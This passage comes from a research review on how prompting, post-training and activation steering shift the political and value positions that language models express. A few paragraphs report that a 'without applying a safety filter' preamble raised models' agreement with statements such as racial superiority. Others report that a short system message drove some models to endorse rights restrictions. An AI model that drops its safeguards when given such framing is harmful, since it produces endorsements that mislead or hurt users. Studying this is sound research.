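| Gemma 3 4B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
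| Gemma 3 12B | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.83 |

In the libertarian-left role, Gemma's agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.94 with size. Some of that rise occurred because larger models already give more libertarian answers without a role. The authoritarian-right role is a harder test because it opposes this default. This role raised the share of authoritarian answers from 0.43 to 0.53 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and from 0.30 to 0.81 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Longer role descriptions typically moved the larger models further but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

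In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in two other model families. They gave models 200,000 short personas, with and without a political label. Adding "right-authoritarian" raised the social score by 3.7 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and by 7.2 in the 70-billion-parameter version. In Qwen2.5, the score rose by 1.4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 6.9 at 72 billion.

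Small models sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the label. The label "left-libertarian" moved the small Qwen2.5 model right by 2.8 points on the economic axis and the large one left by 1.8 points. Two other small models also moved right. In American politics a libertarian usually favours free markets, so these models may have responded only to the "libertarian" half of the label, though Bernardelle and colleagues didn't test this.

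Larger models are not always more controllable, however. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) told four sizes of Qwen2.5 to endorse or reject moral values such as care and loyalty, then gave them the same political test. The values mostly moved all four in the same direction. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, changed its answers least, but the 32-billion model changed its answers more than the 72-billion one.

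High agreement doesn't make a simulated voter realistic either. In the libertarian-left role, the largest Gemma chose a "strongly" option for 85% of the social statements, nearly always on the expected side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most respondents to an American election survey held a highly inconsistent mix of opinions, so a simulated voter who agrees with one camp on 94% of questions is probably a caricature.

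### Why a small model near the centre is not a centrist

The smallest Gemma model stayed near the centre of the political compass in every role, but this doesn't mean its answers were moderate. When given no role, it chose a "strongly" option for nearly 80% of the statements. These answers pointed in both directions equally often and cancelled out, as would happen if they didn't depend on what the statements said.

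When told to be a centrist, the largest Gemma apparently kept much the same opinions but expressed them less firmly. It chose "strongly" options for only 21% of the economic statements and 26% of the social ones, down from 61% and 57% with no role. The direction of its answers changed much less. It gave libertarian answers to 71% of the social statements, compared with 70% with no role.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models score closer to the libertarian left. Debevc and colleagues found the same trend, but their smallest Gemma had no detectable opinions. Larger models may lean further left, or they may only express a similar lean more reliably. A position on the political compass can't distinguish these possibilities.

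### The authoritarian left

Excluding the smallest Gemma model, agreement with the authoritarian-left role averaged 0.74 on the economic axis and 0.48 on the social axis. Debevc and colleagues conclude that the role did not move most models in the authoritarian direction.

Their figures for models with no role suggest otherwise. Without a role, only 37% of the seven models' social answers were authoritarian, so the role added about 11 percentage points. On the economic axis, it raised the share of left-wing answers from 62% to 74%, or 12 points. The role therefore moved both kinds of answer by about the same amount, but the economic answers were already mostly on the required side. The social shift also grew with model size, from 5 points to 12 and then 23 in the three larger Gemma models, and from 5 to 15 across the Qwen models. This growth isn't visible in the table's nearly flat column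 because larger models started further from the target.

The authoritarian-left role is still unusually hard to produce. The same seven models can evidently give authoritarian answers, but they gave them 48% of the time on average in this role, compared with 67% in the authoritarian-right role.

Commercial models show the same gap. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave political roles to seven of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A strongly authoritarian role with no economic views moved all seven to the authoritarian side, and their average fell from about 56 to 6 on a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty). But few answers combined left-wing economics with traditional social views, or right-wing economics with progressive ones, even when the prompt explicitly asked for the combination.

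Refusals don't explain the gap. In an English version of the test, Debevc and colleagues had the models write an answer before choosing an option. A search for refusal phrases found them in only 0.04% of the authoritarian-left answers to social statements.

The written answers point to a problem with the test. In this role, the largest Gemma rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality, and rejected "an eye for an eye" because crime has social causes. The test counts both answers as libertarian, but a supporter of a one-party socialist state could consistently give either. A model that agreed with every statement the test treats as authoritarian would therefore imitate such a person poorly. Debevc and colleagues also suggest that this combination of views may be rare in training text or that post-training may have suppressed it, but their experiment can't distinguish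 between these explanations.

### Shifts caused by language and wording

Changing the language of the test often moved a model's scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, much less than changing its role did. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored −7.4 on the economic axis as a Marxist and +6.9 as a believer in free markets. But it scored only −2.7 with no role, so language matters more when measuring a model's default than when testing whether it can play a role. The roles also kept roughly the same positions relative to one another in every language. Debevc and colleagues therefore see the shifts as measurement drift, with little sign that the models adopt a different political culture in each language.

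One introduction to the test, which told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", had a much larger effect. When models wrote their answers first, it moved the social score towards authoritarian by 0.6 to 3.1 points in all 12 combinations of model and reasoning mode. With no role assigned, agreement with the claim of racial superiority rose by 1.3 steps on the four-step answer scale. Agreement rose by 1.2 steps both for the statement that a one-party state has an advantage in efficiency and for a statement about astrology. Belief in astrology isn't especially authoritarian, so the instruction seems to have made models more likely to agree with any statement.

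Larger models aren't reliably more stable than smaller ones when a prompt is reworded. Bernardelle and colleagues scored the stability of each model's results, with 1 as the most stable. Larger models generally scored higher when the researchers only reordered the answers. But when they reworded the prompt, the large Llama 3.1 scored 0.68 and the small one 0.73, while the small and large Qwen2.5 both scored 0.80.

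Whether the prompt or the model seems to matter more depends on what the researchers vary. Bućan and colleagues found that the assigned role explained 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. They had designed the roles to cover the whole political range, so the roles were almost certain to explain a large share of the variation. In research they cite that kept the role fixed and varied the questionnaire, the choice of model explained more than 90%.

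### Roles in hate-speech and sentiment tasks

Debevc and colleagues also tested whether political roles affect practical work by asking the eight models whether 13,320 English texts were hate speech against groups such as women, Muslims or white people. The average probability that a model gave to "hate" had a standard deviation of at most 0.13 across political roles and their wordings. For most models, the wording of the instruction had an effect of 0.06 to 0.10. A role that moves a model across the compass may therefore change its moderation decisions only modestly.

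In a second task, models judged whether 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative view of their subject. Political roles lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, and the centrist role by 3. Differences between roles tended to be larger in larger models. Ideally a role would have no effect, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the reader's politics. The ability that lets a large model stay in character may make it a worse classifier when the task doesn't call for the character's opinion. Thirty topics are too few to show which roles lower accuracy most.

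### When models endorse limits on human rights

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower political question in free text. They had GPT-4.1 write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts one of 24 rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, half with minor restrictions and half with severe ones. In one severe case, the authorities make people in hurricane shelters wear tracking wristbands, and they search people's phones to stop misinformation.

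The models wrote a paragraph saying whether the government's action was acceptable. GPT-4.1 then scored the paragraph from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement). The researchers repeated this under three framings:

- no system message
- a system message that makes the model a "staunch defender" of individual rights, which it should protect above all else
- a matching message that makes it a staunch defender of government authority and social control

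The steerability score is the highest of the three average scores minus the lowest, so it can't exceed 4. The models averaged 3.10 in English, which means these two short messages moved a typical model across most of the scale.

Gemma 3 27B moved the most. With no system message it averaged 2.27, the second-lowest endorsement of any model, but as a defender of government authority it came close to 5. A model's default caution is therefore a poor guide to how easily a prompt can steer it. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 2.4 in the same role, and since no average can be lower than 1, its steerability score was at most 1.4. Claude was easier to steer in Romanian and Chinese than in English. Samway and colleagues suggest that its safety training, which may be strongest in English, carries over imperfectly to other languages.

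The same two models were at opposite ends of Kim and colleagues' comparison, where Gemma was also the judge. Here GPT-4.1 was the judge, and Gemma still moved the most.

A score near 5 is less convincing as imitation, because a strong supporter of the state could accept three months of compulsory community service and still object to detention without charge.

Samway and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families: Gemma 3 from 4 to 27 billion parameters, Qwen 3 from 8 to 235 billion, and Mistral from 12 to 123 billion. The effects of the framings looked similar across sizes within each family, and Gemma was highly steerable at every size. The researchers caution that size might still matter in larger models or other families.

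### Whether the two results conflict

Debevc and colleagues found that larger models follow roles much better, while Samway and colleagues found little difference between sizes. Both studies tested Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma responded strongly to the human-rights prompts, but the libertarian-left role raised its agreement on the social axis only from 0.57 to 0.63.

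The two tasks require different amounts of inference. A model told to defend government authority is then shown a government using its authority, so the answer is almost contained in the prompt. On the compass, a model has to work out what a left-wing authoritarian would think about punishment or astrology. A similar difficulty might explain why Zephyr, another small model, did poorly on the VSM.

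The human-rights scale may also be too short to show an effect of size. If a small Gemma already scores close to 5 as a defender of authority, a larger one can't score much higher. In the compass results, agreement is near chance for small models, so larger ones have room to improve.

The results are therefore compatible. Size seems to help a model infer what a role implies, while differences between families may have more to do with how fully a model adopts a role it already understands. Limited evidence from newer models fits the second point. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), models represented assigned personas in simulated policy discussions. The models' influence on the outcome varied by only 1.28 percentage points among five Gemini models of different sizes and generations, less than it varied between families. However, influence on a group is only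 an indirect measure of controllability.

The answer format probably contributes too. The human-rights study let models write a paragraph, while the main compass test relied on answer labels, which small models often handle badly. When Debevc and colleagues had models write first and then pick a label, the label matched the written answer 95% of the time overall, but 88% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and 75% for the smallest. Some apparent failures of small models to adopt a role are therefore failures to label their own answers correctly. However, a 12% error rate is too low to explain most of the gap between the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and the larger Gemma models.

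## What post-training does to controllability

Model families of the same size differ in controllability, most likely because their post-training differs. Findings on the effects of post-training seem to conflict. Models trained on human feedback are better at playing an assigned persona, but instruction-tuned models are often worse than their own base models at adjusting to a particular person or group. The second finding is surprising because base models scored close to zero in the comparison of sixteen models.

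### Personas with unusual combinations of views

Few American liberals want more military spending, but in Pew survey data, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested whether models can write as these people would.

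Each persona combined a group (liberal or conservative, white or black, male or female) with a view on a related topic. A persona was incongruous if people in the group were less likely than others to hold the view in the Pew data. Seven models, all now old, wrote 105,000 statements that such people would agree with. GPT-4 classified each statement as supporting the requested view or its opposite, and its labels closely matched those of human raters.

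For political personas, 92.5% of statements supported the requested view when it was typical of the group, but only 75.9% did when it was unusual. The drop was smaller for race (89.1% to 81.2%) and gender (82.8% to 78.1%), and averaged 9.7 percentage points across the three categories. When the prompt gave a political view without a group, 91.6% of statements supported it, so adding a group that fitted the view made little difference. Adding one that didn't fit made models more likely to write the stereotypical opinion, even though the prompt stated the requested view outright. The models' difficulty with the authoritarian-left role may have a similar cause.

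Six of the seven models came from the same base model, Llama 2. The table averages results from the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions over the three topics. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The last column shows the average distance in meaning between statements written for the same persona.

| Post-training | View only | Typical combination | Unusual combination | Variety |
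|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2, instruction tuning | 81.1% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 0.53 |
| Tulu 2, instruction tuning and DPO | 87.8% | 87.4% | 76.9% | 0.45 |
| Llama 2-Chat, human feedback | 90.3% | 89.6% | 79.6% | 0.38 |

Training on preferences raised success for both kinds of persona but left the gap between them at 10 or 11 points. Only comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of a training method, because Llama 2-Chat was also trained on different data. Llama 2-Chat's advantage was larger for views typical of liberals and women than for those typical of conservatives and men.

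Models that supported the requested view more often produced less varied statements. Liu and colleagues measured variety only among statements that supported the requested view, so the drop isn't just a result of models making fewer mistakes. GPT-3.5 supported the requested view in nearly every statement for typical political personas, but its statements scored only 0.19 for variety. A model that gives every supporter of a policy the same reason can get a perfect score for controllability.

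Unusual personas remain difficult for small models. Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, trained three small models to predict real Pew respondents' answers from their backstories. Accuracy rose from about 28% to between 38% and 41%. Before training, all three models scored 13.8% on politics and 24.5% on journalism, which suggests they gave the same answers whoever the persona was. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning which answers are common rather than what makes each person unusual.

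### Adjusting to new information

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt. Capability elicitation draws on a skill the model already has, as when a few translated sentences can get it to translate. The other use, in-context steerability, relies on examples that give the model new information, such as a few of a stranger's survey answers. To be steerable in this way, a model has to start with a range of possible answers and narrow it as it gets more information about the person.

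On tasks of the second kind, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons between the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, and raised it in only seven. On ordinary capability tests, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two.

The models predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey from up to 21 question-and-answer examples. Accuracy counts only a model's top answer. The researchers also measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the person's real answer. The next table converts the average loss back into a typical probability.

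| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruction-tuned | Probability of real answer, base | Probability of real answer, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 22% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 21% | 17% |

The instruction-tuned models chose the right answer almost as often as the base models, but Gemma and Qwen had become far too confident. When they were wrong, they assigned almost no probability to the person's actual answer. The three base models were similar, so the large difference between Llama and the other two must have arisen mostly in post-training. This is some of the clearest evidence that training causes differences between model families.

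Spectrum Tuning is an alternative form of post-training meant to preserve this flexibility. It starts from a base model and works as follows:

1. Choose a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers or writing poems of a certain kind.
2. Write out a description of the task, followed by examples in random order. Leave out the description one time in five.
3. Have the model predict each answer from everything before it, and adjust its parameters according to its loss on the answers alone.
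4. Go through the data only once.

When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all plausible answers. For later answers, it does best by learning from the earlier ones.

On tasks from sources outside the training data, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, but accuracy mostly stayed the same. On the World Values Survey task, the typical probability of the real answer rose to 26% for Gemma, 23% for Qwen and 24% for Llama. Sorensen and colleagues also tested how well models matched the spread of answers in a population. Ordinary instruction tuning made the match worse in 20 of 21 comparisons, while Spectrum Tuning improved on the base model in ten and equalled it in ten.

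Spectrum Tuning produced models that matched populations just as well on average when it started from instruction-tuned models as when it started from base models, so the harm from instruction tuning seems reversible. But Spectrum-Tuned models have weaker general capabilities than instruction-tuned ones and often ignore precise requests such as "in five words".

### Playing a member and reproducing a group

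Overconfidence can explain why both findings hold. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy. One model gives "support" a probability of 60%, and another gives it 95%. "Support" is the most likely answer under both models, so both correctly predict the views of 60% of the group. But the first model has an average loss of 0.67, and the second has 1.23. If each model simulated 100 members, the first would produce about 40 opponents and the second only about five. When a prompt names the view, as in the test by Liu and colleagues, the second model's confidence does no harm and may help it stay on the requested side.

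Human feedback can turn the first model into the second. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, describe how this follows from the standard training objective, which rewards preferred answers and penalises moving away from the starting model. If every answer expressing one view earns Δ more reward than every answer expressing the other, the best solution is

new odds = old odds × e^(βΔ)

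where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. With βΔ = 2, a 60% share becomes 92%. With βΔ = 4, it becomes 99%. A slight majority preference among the people who rate replies can therefore nearly eliminate the minority view.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of having the same models represent a group. In one, the model answered 59 economic questions from a Pew survey as individual members of groups such as Republicans or Protestants, and an LLM judge sorted its free-text replies into the survey's categories. In the other, the model stated what share of the group would choose each option. The table gives the Wasserstein distance from the real answers, so lower is better. Giving every option an equal share would score 0.582.

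| Model | Playing members, base | Playing members, post-trained | Stating shares, base | Stating shares, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Post-training made all three models worse at playing the members of a group, and two of them did worse than a guess of equal shares. But it made two of the three clearly better at describing the same group. Post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. The base models may have done so much better here than on the earlier questionnaires because they continued an interview transcript instead of following an instruction.

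*SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests of how well models simulate people, supports the same conclusion. Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, instruction tuning helped on questions where people mostly agree and hurt where their answers were most diverse. An overconfident model is only slightly wrong when 95% of people really do give the same answer.

### How training can remove control

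Some models resist a view even when the prompt states it plainly, and overconfidence doesn't explain why. Dierking and colleagues produced this kind of resistance on purpose by training GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. The training always favoured one end of a Hofstede dimension, such as collectivism over individualism. On new dilemmas, the models soon chose the favoured side almost every time by default. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to, and Llama's success rate fell almost to zero.

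The researchers asked the models which action fitted each value, to find out whether they were unwilling or unable to follow the instruction. When steering failed, the models usually got this question wrong too, so most failures seemed to come from inability. After brief training in matching actions to values, Llama succeeded more than 90% of the time on both tasks and largely kept its new default. A developer may therefore be able to give a model a strong default without making it hard to steer.

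But the matching questions were worded much like the steering prompts, so the extra training may have taught Llama to read that kind of prompt. The original training was also unusually narrow. It never included an instruction to take the other side, so a model could succeed by picking the collectivist action and ignoring the rest of the prompt. Commercial post-training includes many kinds of instruction and probably reduces controllability much less.

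Reinforcement learning can also improve control, depending on what it rewards. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared several ways to make models answer from a requested perspective, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers worked best.

Real post-training has uneven effects. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time and measured the change in log-odds between two answers, before and after training, in seven pairs of small open models. Depending on the pair, the average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its original size. In OLMo 3, instruction tuning strengthened most effects but weakened those of gender. The pattern in one pair also did little to predict the pattern in another, so a researcher can't assume that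 a persona tested on one model family will work the same way on another.

In a separate comparison with human surveys, Zhou and colleagues found that the version of a model that responded more to personas sometimes matched people's answers less well. Adjusting the models' confidence removed most of this disadvantage, as expected if overconfidence were the cause, but the models still ranked some groups in the wrong order.

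The type of post-training affects controllability even when the base model is the same. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) reports a steering score of 0.3 for the version of OLMo 3 7B trained as a chat assistant and 6.4 for the version trained to reason. The experiment steered the models through their internal activity, so the gap may be different with prompts.

### Training on value profiles and characters

Developers can also train a model directly on the values it should express. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* trained a small add-on to Llama 3.1 8B for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory, then tested the add-ons on dilemmas using the PVQ profiles of 152 real people. For each dilemma, it multiplied each value's relevance by its importance to the person and steered the model towards the two values with the highest products.

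An LLM judge then rated the values in each answer. The rank correlation between these ratings and the person's own profile was 0.13 without personalisation, 0.37 with a prompt naming the target values, 0.38 with the add-ons and 0.52 with both. Telling the model the person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics left the correlation at 0.13. Combining training with a prompt thus worked better than the prompt alone, though power, achievement and related values remained the hardest to express.

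Human readers noticed less of a change, rating the target values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale in answers from the targeted prompt than in ordinary answers. They didn't rate the values in answers from the add-ons, so the only evidence for the largest gain is the LLM judge's ratings.

The same training can also affect model families very differently. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three models of similar size to give one value low ratings in a survey while keeping their ratings of other values unchanged. They then asked the models to judge real disputes from Reddit. Their measure of how much probability moved towards the expected verdict averaged 5.1% for Falcon3, 10.6% for Llama 3.1 and 18.5% for Qwen3. Lowering conformity moved probability slightly away from the expected verdict in all three models, even though the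 survey ratings had changed as intended.

Training on characters can reduce variety further. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave models 1,144 detailed personas and a Big Five questionnaire, then compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans. Their coverage score is the share of these people who are close to at least one simulated persona. Training Llama 3.1 8B on literary characters cut coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 and lowered the rank correlation between assigned and expressed traits from 0.92 to 0.80. The trained model chose the middle answer on the questionnaire 84% of the time, but it used a wider range of answers than any other model on moral questions. The training may therefore have damaged its ability to answer this questionnaire more than its ability to play different people.

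Qwen3 32B kept its controllability but lost variety. Its coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after character training, and was 0.38 in a version that also had reinforcement learning for role-play. The correlation between assigned and expressed traits stayed between 0.92 and 0.94 throughout, so a test of controllability alone would not have detected the loss.

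## Steering through a model's internal activity

Models differ in how fully they comply when prompted to adopt a perspective. Activation steering instead changes the numbers a model computes while it writes, which can make its answer to the same question more conservative or more traditional even though the prompt mentions no perspective.

### From contrasting texts to a direction

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Steering usually takes four steps:

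1. Run the model on contrasting texts, such as some that defend custom and others that praise novelty, and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction.
3. Add a multiple of that direction to the activations at that layer while the model answers a new question.
4. Score the answers for the value, and check that they are still fluent and on topic.

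The third step is the equation

h′ = h + αv

where h is the list of activations, v is the direction and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way.

Suppose each list of activations held only two numbers instead of hundreds or thousands. Two texts defending custom give (4, 7) and (6, 5), which average (5, 6). Two texts praising novelty give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). If the activations partway through an answer are (3, 3), adding v at a strength of 2.5 changes them to (4.5, 5). Measured along v, the novelty texts average 2.8 and the custom texts 7.8, and the answer moves from 4.2 to 6.7. A strength of 20 would move it to 24.2, far beyond either group. The later layers were not trained on such values, so the text may become incoherent.

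The number of texts matters because any two texts also differ in topic and wording. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) credits Turner and colleagues with using the difference between opposing prompts in 2023, and Rimsky and colleagues with averaging over many examples in 2024 to get a more stable direction.

### A left–right direction in three models

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked in three small chat models from 2023 for a direction that separates American liberals from conservatives. They prompted the models for a statement by the president and by each person who served in the 2019–2021 Congress, 552 politicians in all. Political scientists had already used voting records to score these politicians from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

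The researchers recorded the activations of every attention head. These heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words, and Llama-2-7B has 1,024 of them, 32 in each of its 32 layers. For each head, they fitted a linear probe, which predicts a politician's score from a weighted sum of the head's activations. The weights form a direction, so the researchers didn't need to find one by subtracting averages. They fitted each probe on half the politicians and tested it on the other half.

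The first two columns of the table give the correlations between predicted and actual scores. The last column gives the correlation between steering strength and the political slant of the essays the model then wrote.

| Model | Politicians | News outlets | Steered essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.870 | 0.798 | 0.607 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.864 | 0.764 | 0.396 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.885 | 0.720 | 0.381 |

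The predictions average across the 32 best heads. When the researchers shuffled the politicians' scores, the best heads reached only about 0.15, so the probes weren't just finding patterns in noise. More flexible, non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones, which supports the idea that a straight line is enough to describe this perspective.

Party membership could account for much of the first column. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and don't overlap in ideology. A probe that detected only a politician's party and ordered each party's members at random would score 0.75. Reaching 0.87 would require a correlation of about 0.5 within each party. The probes therefore seem to distinguish moderates from hardliners, but much less well than they distinguish Democrats from Republicans.

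The news outlets are a better test of whether the direction is general. Kim, Evans and Schein had the models write as 400 outlets and applied the probes without refitting them. The predictions still correlated with the slant ratings that politically mixed panels had given the outlets, so the probes had learned more than facts about politicians.

The direction works less well outside the United States, where Llama-2's probes had a correlation of 0.531 with the positions of 411 parties. The correlation was above 0.84 in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand but negative in some other countries. A single direction also can't separate economic from social views, as the authoritarian-left role requires. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) instead learns a separate direction for each of several political dimensions.

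### Essays written under steering

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Kim, Evans and Schein tested whether the direction affects what a model writes. They added multiples of it to between 16 and 96 of the most predictive heads, scaling each addition to the usual spread of that head's activity and using strengths from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative). The models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, including immigration and gun control, and GPT-4o rated their slant from 1 to 7.

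Without steering, all three models leaned liberal. A higher steering strength made the essays more conservative, most reliably in Llama-2. The correlations in the table come from runs that steered at least 64 heads, because changing more heads worked better. Steering had the most consistent effect on essays about immigration and abortion, and the least consistent on those about free speech and trust in science.

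The examples show that steering can change a model's reasons even when its verdict stays the same. Llama-2 supported a 2024 American law on nuclear power whichever way the researchers steered it, but at −20 it cited the climate and disadvantaged communities, and at 20 it cited energy security and the danger of relying on Russia and China. A yes-or-no question wouldn't have revealed this difference. The law was newer than the model's training data, so Llama-2 can't have learned these positions from reports of the debate over it.

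Other essays shifted only partly. At 20, Llama-2 wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. An averaged rating could make this contradictory essay look moderate.

GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the average of ten people from across the political spectrum (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but the check covered only 21 essays, all by Llama-2. In the published rating prompt, 7 means strongly liberal, while in the results high scores mean conservative, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale. The sample essays do shift in the stated direction.

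Models can only be steered this way up to a point before their writing loses fluency. Beyond a strength of 30 in either direction, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of each model's essays coherent. At −50, an essay by Mistral on abortion degenerated into repeating a phrase about being unable to work.

### Compared with prompting

The political study didn't test whether asking the model for a conservative essay would have worked as well as steering. Newer comparisons give little support to the view Miehling and colleagues accepted in 2024, that activation steering is generally more effective than prompting.

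In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Ziwen Xu, Kewei Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their benchmark, SteerEval, sets each target at three levels of detail. For a personality trait such as autonomy, at the first level the answer only has to express autonomy. The second level specifies how, for example by presenting decisions as the speaker's own. The third requires particular wording, such as the term "self-authored".

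GPT-4.1 mini gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 4, for how well it expressed the target, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The harmonic mean of the three ratings is low if any one of them is low. The table shows this mean for the personality targets, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Level 1, trait | Level 2, manner | Level 3, wording |
|---|---|---|---|
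| No steering | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Prompt | 2.74 | 3.02 | 3.28 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.17 | 3.43 | 3.49 |
| Difference of averages | 2.82 | 3.05 | 0.07 |
| Trained direction (RePS) | 2.90 | 3.31 | 1.23 |

Ziwen Xu and colleagues conclude that activation steering can match prompting at the first level but falls substantially behind at the second and third. This fits their results across all kinds of target better than their results for personality, where both activation methods in the table slightly beat the plain prompt at the first two levels and collapse only at the third. A direction averaged over many texts keeps what they have in common, so it is poorly suited to producing one exact phrase. Someone who wants a model to express a value rarely needs an exact phrase, so the third level matters more for controlling format than for controlling perspective.

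Prompts with examples still scored higher at every level. At the first level, their advantage came from the quality of the answers. The trained direction expressed the trait more strongly, averaging 2.92 against 2.78 for the prompt with examples, but it did more damage to fluency or instruction following. The activation methods also had more help, since the researchers gave them 70 training examples per target and tuned their strength on separate questions.

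VALUEFLOW's appendix contains a less favourable result for values. Kim and colleagues built a direction for each Schwartz value in Qwen3-32B and tried strengths from −10 to 10. They found only limited control, even though they reported the largest effect in each direction, which makes the method look better. A second technique, which trained a small add-on to feed values into the model without words, was also weak. They tested both techniques only on this model.

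### Steering towards Chinese social values

Yuemei Xu, Kexin Xu and colleagues (2026) had more success with values in *Same Values, Different Languages?*. They steered four open models towards twelve values that the Chinese government promotes, including harmony, patriotism, equality and the rule of law. They built dilemmas from topics in the newspaper *People's Daily*. In each dilemma, one choice upholds a value and the other sacrifices it for something else, such as personal gain. They used 12,000 dilemmas to find the directions and another 2,400 per language to test them.

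The direction for each value is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of choice. The method adds this direction only at the layers where those averages are furthest apart. It also uses a gate, which allows the addition only when the model's current activations already point sufficiently in that direction.

The models rated how much they agreed with the choice that upheld the value. The table shows their average scores, apparently out of 100, across tests in Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian.

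| Model | Without steering | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6 | +8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.6 | +5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3 | +1.3 |

Agreement rose in all 16 combinations of model and language, by 5.87 points on average. The average falls to 4.0 without two large gains, Mistral's in Chinese (19.85) and Llama's in Russian (18.12). High starting scores left little room for improvement, but they don't explain the largest model's small gain, because Qwen3-8B started slightly higher and gained four times as much.

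Two other results make it less likely that these scores rose only because steering made the models agree with everything. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between the two actions, steering increased how often it picked the one that upheld the value by 5.6 to 9.3 percentage points, depending on the language. Choices in favour of the rule of law rose from 64% to 94% in Japanese, while choices in favour of freedom barely changed in Chinese. Steering also improved scores on a separate Chinese safety test in which models write their own answers.

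Steering seemed to reduce general ability only slightly, with Qwen3-8B losing at most half a point on three groups of exam questions. But the gate should keep steering off for many such questions, so this result shows that the whole system is fairly safe to leave running, not that steering itself is harmless. The study also has no prompting baseline, so a one-line instruction to respect the rule of law might have worked as well.

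### Why layer and strength matter

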